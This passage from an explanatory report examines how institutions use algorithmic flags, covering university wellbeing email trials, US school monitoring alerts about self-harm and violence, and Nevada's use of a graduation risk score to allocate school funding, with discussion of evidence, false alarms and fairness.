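| Withdrew before second semester | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) | 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.8) |

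Most students in the comparison never got a targeted email, so these intervals understate the uncertainty about its effect. In the survey group, only 692 of the 2,010 students analysed got one. If the general email had no effect, the estimated effect of a targeted one would be about three times the figure in the table, or 1.3 points (−2.9 to 5.5). The trial therefore can't rule out an increase of 5.5 points, which would be a big success given that about 6% of the control students sought support. TASO also compared flagged students with control students who had equally low scores, and again found no significant difference.

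Most students did not open the emails. The general one had an open rate of 13%. Of the students flagged by the survey, 54% opened their targeted email, as did 41% of those flagged by analytics, but only 6.8% and 1.7% respectively clicked on a link. TASO suggests that the survey group may have clicked more overall because more of its members got targeted emails. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is wider when only targeted emails are counted. Students who have just told the university that they feel low are presumably more interested in a link to a counsellor than students who have missed some classes.

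The wording of the offer may matter too. Of the 558 students whose email recommended counselling, 50 (9.0%) registered for counselling, compared with 33 of the 555 (5.9%) whose email recommended self-help. The difference is 3 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.1 to 6.1. A trial would need roughly 1,200 students per group, about twice as many as here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

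The university had also hoped that the emails would bring in students who would not normally ask for help, perhaps before their problems became severe, but there is little sign that they did. Among students who registered for counselling, those who had been emailed scored about the same on a distress questionnaire as those from the control group (20.6 against 21.3).

### Did the flags fail as well?

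Times Higher Education's *Student well-being ‘nudges’ have ‘no measurable impact’* describes the results accurately, since an effect can be real but too small for a trial to measure. *Nudge emails don’t work but humans do*, a commentary on the British higher-education website Wonkhe, makes a stronger claim in its title. Concluding that the universities had both picked the wrong students and sent them the wrong thing would go further than either title.

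The results for the emails can't support the first half of that conclusion. Emails that persuaded one in 50 students who needed support to ask for it would produce about 14 extra requests if all 692 students flagged by the survey needed support, and about seven if only half did. Among the 2,010 students analysed, those are increases of 0.7 and 0.3 points. Both are well inside the interval of −1.0 to 1.9, as is zero, so the results couldn't distinguish a perfect list from one that was half wrong.

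The overlap between the two flags is much better evidence about identification, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone read an email. It counts against using analytics to find students with low wellbeing, but not against using the survey for that purpose or using analytics to find students who might leave.

### Does low wellbeing cause low attendance?

Universities that answer poor attendance with a link to wellbeing services are making an assumption about causes. TASO sets it out and proposes an alternative:

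- The usual assumption is that trouble with money or academic work lowers a student's wellbeing, and low wellbeing then makes the student disengage.
- In the alternative, trouble with money or academic work causes both the low wellbeing and the disengagement.

A student might work night shifts to pay the rent, sleep through morning lectures and feel wretched. Under the first model, counselling should improve both their mood and their attendance. Under the second, they may feel better after counselling but will still sleep through morning lectures, and a bursary would do more for their attendance.

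It is plausible that the same troubles cause both low wellbeing and low engagement, but Northumbria's figures don't favour this explanation over the usual assumption that one problem causes the other. Both models predict a good deal of overlap between students with low wellbeing and those with low engagement, and there was hardly any. It seems more likely that many students disengage for reasons that don't make them unhappy, and that many unhappy students keep up with their work. A university could test the models by randomly offering flagged students either wellbeing support or help with money and study, and then comparing their attendance.

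Staff at Staffordshire also questioned whether attendance data should trigger messages about wellbeing. Disability is another possible reason for absence. In the notice group, 36% of students with a declared disability fell below the attendance threshold at least once, compared with 26% of other students. Some of these disabled students may have needed a lecture recording or an accessible room, which a link to counselling would not provide.

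TASO advises universities to check whether the students their analytics flag are the same ones identified by other methods, such as a wellbeing survey, and to reconsider the support they offer if not. This is good advice and easy to follow, because a university needs only the four numbers in a table like Northumbria's. It should compare the overlap with what chance would produce. Nottingham Trent University's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable Notes* add that universities should decide whether they want analytics to help them understand students' mental health in general or to trigger help for individuals. A weak link between flags and wellbeing may still be useful for general understanding, but a precision of 21% is a poor basis for choosing what kind of help to offer an individual.

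### Consent and staff time

A survey finds low wellbeing more directly than analytics data does, but it reaches fewer students. At Northumbria, 87% of the 24,575 enrolled students let the university use their analytics data, but only 61% let it use their survey answers as well. If the 9,463 students who did not agree to both had low wellbeing at the same rate as those in the trial, a system that needed both permissions would miss about 1,500 students with low wellbeing. The number could be higher, since struggling students may be less willing to share how they feel.

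Just over half of all students gave the further consent needed to join the trial. Women were more likely to take part than men (56% against 50%), and students from minority ethnic backgrounds were more likely to take part than White students (59% against 51%). The results may therefore not apply to the rest of the university.

Flagging more students also creates more work for staff. Northumbria's counselling team had 14 practitioners, and the two methods flagged 3,093 students among those who consented, or about 220 per practitioner. Six practitioners joined a focus group. They welcomed the emails and thought most students who came forward needed the service, but said the team would need more resources to cope with many more students. The emails also went out around half-term, when fewer staff were available.

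These practitioners did not want to review the flags themselves. One imagined having a list of 100 students who had ignored an offer of help, and wondered whether the team would be responsible for them. Another worried that contacting people who hadn't asked for help could come close to harassment. These are serious objections to a routine in which a person checks every flag. A university that gives staff a list should also tell them how many times to try to contact each student and when they may stop.

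At East Anglia, a member of staff wanted to raise the attendance threshold so that more students would get an email, but pointed out that advisers would then have to do more work with them. Someone has to spend time with any student who replies, even if the email costs nothing to send.

### Cheap messages and human contact

TASO warns universities not to dismiss light-touch messages based on these trials, because such messages have worked elsewhere in education and health. The financial aid reminders in Athey and colleagues' experiment are one example, but students only had to complete a form. Asking for counselling is a much bigger step, and a student who has stopped coming to class may have no single task to complete. Messages are therefore more promising when the student needs to do something small and specific, such as booking a resit or applying for an extension.

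A message that costs almost nothing is worth sending even if its effect is tiny, and none of these trials was large enough to rule out a tiny effect. As with the phone call in the earlier examples, no one needs to verify a flag first. But the analytics system behind the flag can be expensive, and TASO suggests that universities weigh its cost separately. Students will also read only so many emails. Northumbria's counsellors thought that students already got too many, and each irrelevant message may make the next one easier to ignore.

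The second half of Wonkhe's title, that "humans do" work, refers to two other studies that TASO commissioned. One examined gym and art sessions at St Mary's University in Twickenham. The other examined one-to-one coaching at Leeds Trinity University for "global majority" students, a term for people from Black, Asian and other ethnic groups that are minorities in Britain. Wonkhe describes both as small. They involved different students at different universities from the message trials, so they can't show that a person would have succeeded where an email did not. Students who attend a gym session or coaching meeting have also already taken up an offer of support, which most flagged students never did.

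Nottingham Trent's trial compared calls with emails more directly and found no advantage for calls. However, the callers were strangers from a central team, and a student at East Anglia told researchers that they would not discuss their struggles with someone they did not already know. A useful next trial would compare a call from a tutor who already knows the student, an email, and no contact.

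## Alerts about self-harm from school monitoring software

Many US schools use software that scans what students write and search for on school laptops and accounts, and alerts staff to students who may be about to kill themselves or attack someone. Universities that email students about low wellbeing can wait a few days for a reply, but someone could die if a school takes a day to respond to one of these alerts. A wrong response can also do harm. In Tennessee, a joke in a school chat led to the arrest of a 13-year-old.

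The best-known products include Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Bark. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. The article is part of an investigation by the Seattle Times, the Associated Press and six other newsrooms.

### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Gaggle's machine-learning model scans school devices at all hours, and personal devices while a student is logged in to a school account. When it finds possible signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in the rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

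Bark scans text, images and video in English and Spanish, and can alert parents as well as schools, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study that used the company's data.

Beacon sorts its alerts by severity. The most serious grade is "active planning", which GoGuardian's *24/7 letter template* defines as behaviour such as writing a suicide note. "Suicide ideation" covers statements like "I want to die" with no sign of a plan. "Self harm" covers a wish to injure oneself without dying, and "help & support" covers searches for help for oneself or a friend. According to GoGuardian's *Alert phases*, a company team reviews active-planning alerts around the clock for schools that have that service. Schools choose how sensitive the software is to each kind of risk and which staff it notifies.

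*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that 12 monitor students outside school at all hours, but only six mention a human review team. It lists Gaggle among those without one, which conflicts with Bryan and Lurye's account and an earlier one in Education Week (2021), so the websites may leave out some human review.

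At night, the first call may go to a principal's mobile phone or to the police. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a study of suicide-risk monitoring published in 2023. Its researchers write in Time that many schools automatically send weekend and holiday alerts to local police because no staff are available to read them. The person who decides how to respond to those alerts may know nothing about the student.

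### How many alerts are false?

Companies don't usually publish their rates of false alarms, so the best figures come from public records requests. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. That implies a precision of a little over a third, even though Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already discarded the most obvious mistakes. The share of alerts about students in real danger was probably much lower, since an alert could count as an issue without involving a threat to life.

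In one year, monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four, perhaps because students there do more creative writing. One of them had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

A single assignment can produce many false alarms. An administrator in Missouri arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class, according to Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024). A reviewer could easily dismiss all 26 and overlook a student who really was in danger.

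Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms, because very few students are in immediate danger in any given week. Suppose 10 of a district's 50,000 students are in danger one week. The software flags 9 of them and 1% of everyone else, about 500 students. A company reviewer then discards 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, one real case, which leaves 8 real alerts and about 25 false ones.

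| | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Passed on by the reviewer | 8 | 25 | 24% |

The reviewer makes the list far more useful, but about three-quarters of the students on it are still not in immediate danger. The school also never hears about two of the ten students in immediate danger.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. According to *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025), about 20% of US high school students report having seriously considered suicide. If the software were meant to identify those students and had the same error rates, about 96% of its alerts would be correct. A company could therefore report high precision without showing that its alerts identify students in immediate danger. A counsellor who follows up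 a false alarm may also still find a student who needs help.

### When adults misread a message

The girl arrested in Tennessee in August 2023 had been chatting with classmates who teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and could not talk to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

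She did write the sentence the software flagged, and her mother agrees that the sentence was wrong. The mistake was treating it as a plan when the earlier messages in the chat made that unlikely. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment".

In Lawrence, administrators called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had detected possible nudity. In a newspaper story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one student said that security guards pulled her out of class. She later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The system had automatically deleted the flagged photos from the students' school accounts, and a school can't check an alert properly without the evidence. Some students could prove the mistake only because they had their own copies.

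Reason describes a 16-year-old in Missouri whose family said police woke them in the middle of the night after a poem triggered an alert. A poem can be a warning, so checking on her was reasonable. Whether police needed to do it, and at that hour, depended on what the poem said and whether anyone could have phoned her parents first.

### Students reached in time

School staff and health care providers also told RAND of cases in which monitoring found a student at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed, according to K-12 Dive. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor, who gets three or four alerts a month, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school contacts them.

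These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes identify students nobody was worried about. They can't show how many of those students would otherwise have died, because most people who think about suicide, or even plan it, do not kill themselves, and a friend or parent might have stepped in anyway. Successes are also easier to collect than failures, because there is no alert to report when the software misses a student.

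Education Week reported that Gaggle said it saved 1,408 lives in one year, based on reports from school districts and on flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. For the 6 million students Gaggle now covers, that would be about 23 deaths prevented per 100,000 students. The suicide rate among older US teenagers is only about 10 per 100,000 a year. Most of the 1,408 students would therefore probably have survived without an alert, though many may still have needed help badly.

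In Neosho, Missouri, an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted GoGuardian's Beacon software, and the company credits Beacon with a fall to zero, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. At that rate, about one year in seven would have no deaths by chance alone. Several such years in a row would be harder to explain by chance, but a district may well buy software after an unusually bad period, and may add counsellors or training at the same time.

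### Do fewer young people die where schools use Beacon?

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compares 65 US counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for region and population.

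An effect of that size would be extraordinary, and the comparison can't establish it. Districts chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that did may also have spent more on mental health or been affected differently by the pandemic. County rates presumably include many young people whose schools didn't use the software. If half of a county's young people attended monitored schools, suicides among those students would have had to fall by more than half to lower the county's rate by 26%.

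The preprint states that it can't support firm conclusions about cause. GoGuardian (2025) promotes the result in a blog post that invites readers to request a demonstration. A footnote in the post begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company's staff did some of the work. An independent trial that randomly chose which districts got the software first would be far more convincing. Even a large trial might include too few deaths to measure an effect on suicide, but it could still compare attempts, hospital visits and the number of students who get treatment.

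The evidence on accuracy is even weaker. RAND's researchers write that no study has followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed.

### Students who know someone is reading

Monitoring might also make students less willing to look for help. After Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. The Vancouver counsellor said students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. If students in trouble do this more than others, the alerts will become less useful over time. But one student near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to get a message to staff.

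Alerts can also reveal things that have little to do with safety. At least six students in Vancouver may have been outed to school officials after they wrote about their sexuality or gender. The reporters learned this because the district had accidentally given them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents.

Burke and colleagues provide some of the only data on relationships after an alert. They surveyed 217 parents who had just received a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian, an app that parents install on a child's phone. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. Most (62%) said the alert had improved their relationship with their child, but about a quarter said their child now trusted them less. The researchers did not survey the children, and parents who volunteer for such a survey may handle these conversations better than most. A school alert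 may feel different because it comes from an institution that can punish the student.

### Lawsuits and changes up to late 2026

The school board in Durham, North Carolina, voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The Lawrence school district kept Gaggle but changed its settings to reduce false alarms. In summer 2025, current and former students sued the district, alleging that it searches everyone's work without suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, has sued for records of how another district monitors laptops.

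In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that she had planned her suicide and funeral with its AI on a school-issued computer. The EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, states that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Google's Gemini chatbot by March 2026, and that neither her parents nor the school received an alert. No court has ruled on these claims, but they raise the question of whether a school's monitoring software covers the chatbots its students use. By July 2026, GoGuardian was advertising expanded oversight of AI tools for Beacon.

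### How to check an alert when time is short

The best way to check a suicide alert is to talk with the student, which is also the first step in helping them. A school therefore doesn't need to confirm the danger before someone makes contact. A second reading test, by contrast, can delay help by weeks.

The rule for acting on a flag leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that reaching a student in danger does 1,000 units of good and an unnecessary conversation does 1 unit of harm. A conversation is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. Even the unreviewed alerts in the earlier example carry a 1.8% risk, well above that threshold. But few districts have the staff to hold 509 conversations every week, and this is the strongest argument for having a reviewer.

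Whoever receives the alert should first read the full context, which takes only a few minutes. According to GoGuardian's *Review a 24/7 alert*, a Beacon alert that the company's team has escalated includes screenshots, browsing history and the reason for the escalation. The notification email leaves out the content that triggered the alert, so someone who acts on the email alone has not seen the evidence. The surrounding text may show that the words come from a song or a class assignment, or that another person wrote them. One Lawrence student told Lurye that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

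If the context doesn't clearly explain the alert, a trained adult should talk to the student privately the same day, or immediately if there are signs of a plan. The adult should ask directly about suicide. Burke and colleagues say it is mistaken to believe that asking will put the idea into a student's head. About three-quarters of the parents they surveyed asked about suicide.

The adult is less likely to rely on a general impression when using a standard set of questions. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, for instance, includes questions about whether the student wishes to be dead, has thought about a method, intends to act, has a plan, or has already attempted suicide. The answers help staff decide whether the student needs a safety plan and a follow-up meeting or an emergency evaluation.

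*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, a study of a chatbot for schools, describes a routine that automates part of this. When the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks questions like those on the Columbia scale, gives the number of a crisis line, helps the student write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. This review is a good idea because students often hide suicidal thoughts. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of such thoughts or self-injury had never told their parents. But 24 hours is too long if a student has written a suicide note.

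At night, staff should usually phone a parent first, unless the alert suggests that the danger is at home. They can say they are worried about the student's safety without repeating everything the student wrote, which would protect a student who isn't out to their family.

All of this needs trained people. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three years, roughly the cost of employing one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

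### Police and punishment

A police welfare check may be the right choice when a student seems to be in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them. But it can frighten a child or turn violent, so it needs stronger evidence than a phone call does. If an unnecessary visit does 100 units of harm and the benefit is still 1,000, the risk should be above about 9% to justify a visit. In the example, only the reviewed alerts exceed that threshold. Once a parent has answered the phone and is sitting with the student, a visit adds very little, so the threshold becomes much higher.

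Involuntary hospitalisation needs a face-to-face assessment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation. Many of the alerts may have been serious, or officers may have been too quick to use the law, and the count alone can't show which. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these evaluations as traumatic.

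Discipline and criminal charges require far stronger evidence. If punishing a student who meant no harm is nine times as bad as punishing a guilty one is good, a school should be at least 90% sure before it punishes anyone, and no alert alone provides close to that certainty. Urgency doesn't justify acting on weaker evidence, because punishment can wait until staff have heard the student's side. When the alert is about violence, staff can gather the missing evidence through a threat assessment, which examines whether the student has a target, a plan and access to weapons, and distinguishes a joke or an angry remark from a serious intention. If staff find a credible plan, they should call the police at once.

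The law can make it harder for staff to check the context of an alert before acting on it. Since 2023, Tennessee has required schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which encourages staff to report a threat before asking about its context. Schools can also make poor decisions without such a law. A teacher told RAND's researchers that the school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of arranging a meeting with a counsellor.

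## Nevada's use of a risk score to allocate school funding

In Nevada, a risk score alone determines whether a school gets extra money for a student. Since 2023–24, the state has paid a supplement for students whom a company's software rates least likely to graduate on time. Nevada was the first state to use such a score in its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state by the research organisation WestEd.

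### A score designed for counsellors

The GRAD score (Graduation Related Analytic Data) comes from Infinite Campus, whose software every Nevada school district uses to keep student records. It runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means higher risk. A machine-learning model calculates it daily from about 75 factors, including grades, absences, behaviour incidents, changes of school and how often parents log in to the school's website.

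In *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale*, Christie, Jarratt and colleagues (2019) say they built the model to help overworked school counsellors find the students who most needed attention. The software gives each student an overall score and separate scores for attendance, behaviour, coursework and stability. It also estimates how much the overall score would rise if each of these improved, but Nevada's funding rule uses only the overall score. Infinite Campus' *Early Warning*, a guide for school staff, warns that an event such as a natural disaster can change a score and that an intervention may not suit every student.

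Lieberman (2024) reports in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* that Infinite Campus has given Nevada figures showing that the predictions are about 95% accurate. This is probably the AUC, which Schaaf and Budijono give as 0.947 in *Understanding the GRAD Score*, a company presentation to the state. If so, the figure measures how well the model ranks students and doesn't mean that 95% of those it marks as at risk will fail to graduate.

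The 2019 test gives a better idea of how reliable the labels are. In 16% of over three million yearly student records, the student dropped out, was held back or was expelled that year or later. When Christie and colleagues flagged the riskiest 16% of records, 72% of the flags were correct, and the model missed 28% of the records it should have flagged. The test used records of complete school years, whereas Nevada counts its at-risk students around 1 October, so the scores used for funding may be less accurate.

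### From free lunches to the lowest fifth

Nevada law used to count students as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, a common sign of low income. But a school with enough low-income students can give free lunches to everyone, and Nevada then counted every student there as at risk. In 2023, Senate Bill 503 limited the category to "the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of help to graduate. The law lets the State Board of Education choose how to measure that need, and the state uses the GRAD score.

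Around 1 October, the education department finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth of students, which was 72 in the first year. It then excludes students who are learning English or receive special education, because schools get separate funding for them. In the following school year, the district receives a supplement for each remaining student, equal to 35% of the state's basic amount per student. In the 2025 financial year, the basic amount was $9,414 and the supplement was $3,294.

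The table uses figures from *At-Risk Definition History* (2024) by the Commission on School Funding, a state body that advises on the formula.

| | 2022 financial year | 2024 financial year |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted as at risk | Students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | Lowest fifth of GRAD scores, minus students funded in other categories |
| Students | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Supplement per student | $243 | $3,137 |
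| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

Lieberman gives a higher count of 288,000 students for 2022–23, the last year of the lunch-based definition. The supplement per student rose almost thirteenfold, partly because the state more than tripled the total. If the state had divided the new total among the original 247,286 students, each would have brought in about $803.

### Which schools gained and which lost?

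At the rates in the table, a school gained money if at least 8% of its former at-risk students still counted as at-risk (243 / 3,137). Statewide, the new count of at-risk students was about 26% of the old one.

Carson City was among the districts that gained funding. Its at-risk count fell by more than 2,000, but the larger supplement more than made up for the drop, and the district created a new post at each school to help struggling students. This comes from the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times article.

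At the three Mater Academy charter schools near Las Vegas, the number of students counted as at-risk fell from about 1,700 to 45, according to Lieberman. At the rates in the table, the schools' supplement would have dropped from about $413,000 to $141,000. Renee Fairless, who runs the schools, was considering cuts to after-school tutoring. Some of her students bring in money as English learners instead, so the at-risk count alone understates the support the schools receive.

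Other schools had few or no students left in the at-risk category. Somerset Academy's Stephanie campus had more than 250 low-income students, about a dozen of them homeless, but none counted as at risk. Another charter school had three at-risk students out of 800, and all three had graduated by the time the money came.

Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns for school funding, told the Commission about a school where at least 1,300 of roughly 2,000 students were verifiably low-income but only 45 counted as at risk. The school reportedly had to cut its budget by several million dollars. The new definition can hardly explain the whole cut, because 2,000 students at $243 each would have brought in only about half a million dollars.

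### Why the state narrowed the list

State officials argue that the lunch count included many students who didn't need extra help and spread the money too thinly. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the education department, told Lieberman that a school can't provide any services for $200 a student. Infinite Campus also points out that many students who qualify for free lunches will graduate without difficulty.

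Tanner and colleagues found that the score identifies students with serious problems. In 2023–24, 60% of at-risk students scored at the lowest level in reading and writing, compared with 26% of other students. About 96% of at-risk students were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. But the model already uses academic results and lunch eligibility, so these figures are weak evidence that its predictions are right. Tanner and colleagues assume, without testing, that the model predicts graduation accurately.

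Educate Nevada Now objects that the state chose the number of students first, then set the cut-off to match. The group obtained a promotional video in which Infinite Campus advertised that customers could adjust the cut-off to fit the number of students they wanted to serve. In *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, the group accepts that the state may need to temporarily restrict eligibility, but opposes a permanent limit.

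Officials have pointed out that the new count is close to the 19% of students who don't graduate on time. That is a poor reason for choosing a fifth, since the students flagged may not be the ones who fail to graduate on time. A fixed share also doesn't change with need, so a fifth of students would still qualify if every student's risk halved or doubled.

The size of the supplement is hard to justify as well. Educate Nevada Now points out that the consultants who recommended an at-risk weight of 30% to 35% meant it for all lunch-eligible students. David Knight, who studies education finance at the University of Washington, told Lieberman there was "zero research" on how much more it costs to educate a student with a score of 72. The smaller group selected by the risk score may well need more than an extra 35% per student.

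### Losing the money after improving

One principal told Educate Nevada Now about a student who had been homeless for a year. Administrators sometimes picked the student up to prevent absences. The student was on track to graduate, so the school got no at-risk money for this work.

The score predicts what will happen to a student who is already getting help. Before withdrawing money, the state needs to know what would happen without that help, which is the Y(0) in the earlier discussion of risk and benefit. A successful programme can raise its students' scores and lose its funding as a result. Educate Nevada Now calls this "punishing success" in its article *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026).

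Tanner and colleagues report that between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 16,984 students, or 27% of those who had qualified, lost their eligibility because of their GRAD scores, while 19,055 others gained it. Nobody knows how many of the 16,984 had improved. Some were probably close to the cut-off and crossed it because of a difference of a few absences. A student can also move out of the lowest fifth because other students' scores have fallen.

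In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the total fell by only 49 from 53,670. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the total fell by 36%. The district's at-risk funding dropped from $15 million to $10 million in 2024, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. The district kept its existing programmes, but a representative told lawmakers that repeated swings like this would be hard to cope with.

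Educate Nevada Now would prefer direct certification, which identifies students whose families already receive certain kinds of public assistance. Under that method, Washoe's count would have fallen by only 7%, and students would not lose eligibility by doing better at school. But more students would share the money. Tanner and colleagues' figures imply that about 150,000 students would qualify, while Educate Nevada Now expects 90,000 to 100,000. Dividing about $200 million among them would provide between $1,300 and $2,200 per student.

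At present a student with a score of 72 may bring in over $3,000, while one with a score of 73 brings in nothing. Knight and *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (New America, 2024) both suggest reducing the supplement gradually as scores rise. A small change in a score would then cause only a small change in funding. The state could also keep paying for a student for two or three years after their score improves, which would give schools time to find out whether the student still needs help.

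### Who can check or contest a score?

Infinite Campus has published the list of factors its model uses but keeps secret how the model combines them. Selena Torres, a state legislator who also runs a charter school, argues that this makes it hard for schools to design suitable support. The software stores each student's yearly scores, so the state could compare old scores with graduation records, as Perdomo and colleagues did for Wisconsin's dropout score. New America's claim that nobody can meaningfully evaluate the model without knowing the weights is therefore too strong.

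Critics might also learn less than they hope from a list of weights. In *Taking the Mystery Out of Early Warning*, Gordee and Schaaf of Infinite Campus explain that a factor's importance differs from one student to another. Five missed days may count against a student with low grades but not against one with high grades.

Secrecy is a bigger problem because the model changes every year. In February 2024, the company listed eligibility for free lunches among the factors with the most weight. Gordee and Schaaf's later presentation lists it among those with low predictive value. The change may have made the model more accurate, but it could also move money between schools without a vote by any public body.

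In its first year, the model used race, gender and country of birth. One principal told Educate Nevada Now that a boy had qualified while a girl with an otherwise identical record had not. The company said gender had very little weight, but even a small weight can decide the result for a student close to the cut-off. The company removed all three factors before the 2024–25 school year. A high-risk label could stigmatise a student in Wisconsin, but in Nevada it brings money to the school, so the main injustice would be to underestimate a group's risk.

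The score also depends on the data schools enter. *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*, an article in The Nevada Independent, describes an evaluation by the Guinn Center, a policy research group. Some principals didn't know what the 75 factors were, so they may not have recorded all the relevant information. Others worried that schools could exaggerate behaviour problems to get more money. A school might also lose money by persuading more parents to log in to its website, if logins lower the model's estimate of risk.

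Staff can see a student's score every day and correct mistakes in the record, but this wouldn't help the homeless student, whose record may be accurate. The Commission's account of the rule includes no procedure for a teacher or parent to argue that a student needs help despite a good score. Such appeals would need an independent reviewer, because the school has a financial interest in the result. Because the rule covers a fixed fifth of students, adding one on appeal would also mean removing another.

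### What evidence would this use need?

The first requirement is to test October scores against later graduation in Nevada, with separate results for each grade and group of students. The test should include students who change schools. Christie and colleagues left out students whose outcome they didn't know, such as those who had transferred outside the company's system. In Nevada, about 17% of at-risk students left the state's public schools within a year, some because they had graduated.

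Even perfect predictions of graduation would not show that the students rated least likely to graduate need the most money. A student may graduate with poor reading skills, or do well academically while suffering from depression. The state would therefore need to compare the score with teachers' and counsellors' separate assessments of need, and find out what suitable support costs.

It would also need to know whether the money helps. Tanner and colleagues studied schools that received extra support because they had the lowest of the state's five ratings. According to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025), that support raised maths scores in Clark County by 0.33 standard deviations, with a smaller gain for at-risk students. This is encouraging evidence for supporting whole schools, but the study did not measure the effect of at-risk funding.

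Comparing students just above and below the cut-off, as in Wisconsin, might not work in Nevada because the money goes to schools. *Updates Regarding the Use of Weighted Funding under the Pupil-Centered Funding Plan* (Canavero, 2025) lists what schools may buy with it, including teaching outside normal hours, reading centres and teacher training, some of which could benefit students on both sides of the cut-off. The state could instead phase in a change to the formula in randomly chosen districts and compare their students' progress with that of students elsewhere.

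### Does the score still decide funding?

The rule was still in force in May 2026, and the state was reconsidering it. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 460, requires the Commission to re-evaluate the at-risk indicator. In November 2025, its members discussed ways to smooth changes in funding and asked for work on a simpler, more transparent index that could match the score's accuracy. The State Board was also considering other measures, including chronic absence and direct certification.

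In March 2024, the Commission on School Funding voted in favor of removing the fixed one-fifth share from the law and letting the State Board decide every two years how many students qualify. The Commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists this change as one of four possible subjects for the single bill the Commission may propose. The change would allow more students to qualify, but it wouldn't stop the state from using the GRAD score. In February 2026, the Commission also supported paying more than one supplement for a student who is both at risk and learning English, if the state provides more money.

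Sheehan (2026) notes in a December opinion article, *Nevada School Funding Panel Revives Push for Higher Property and Sales Taxes*, that the Commission's recommendations do not bind lawmakers. The Legislature opens on 1 February 2027. The State Board can replace the GRAD score without a new law, but only the Legislature can remove the fixed fifth.

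## What European and British law require of the person reviewing a flag

Nevada's funding rule gives nobody the power to overrule a student's score. Two European Union laws, by contrast, provide for a human reviewer in certain decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the developers and users of some AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

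### Which education systems are high-risk?

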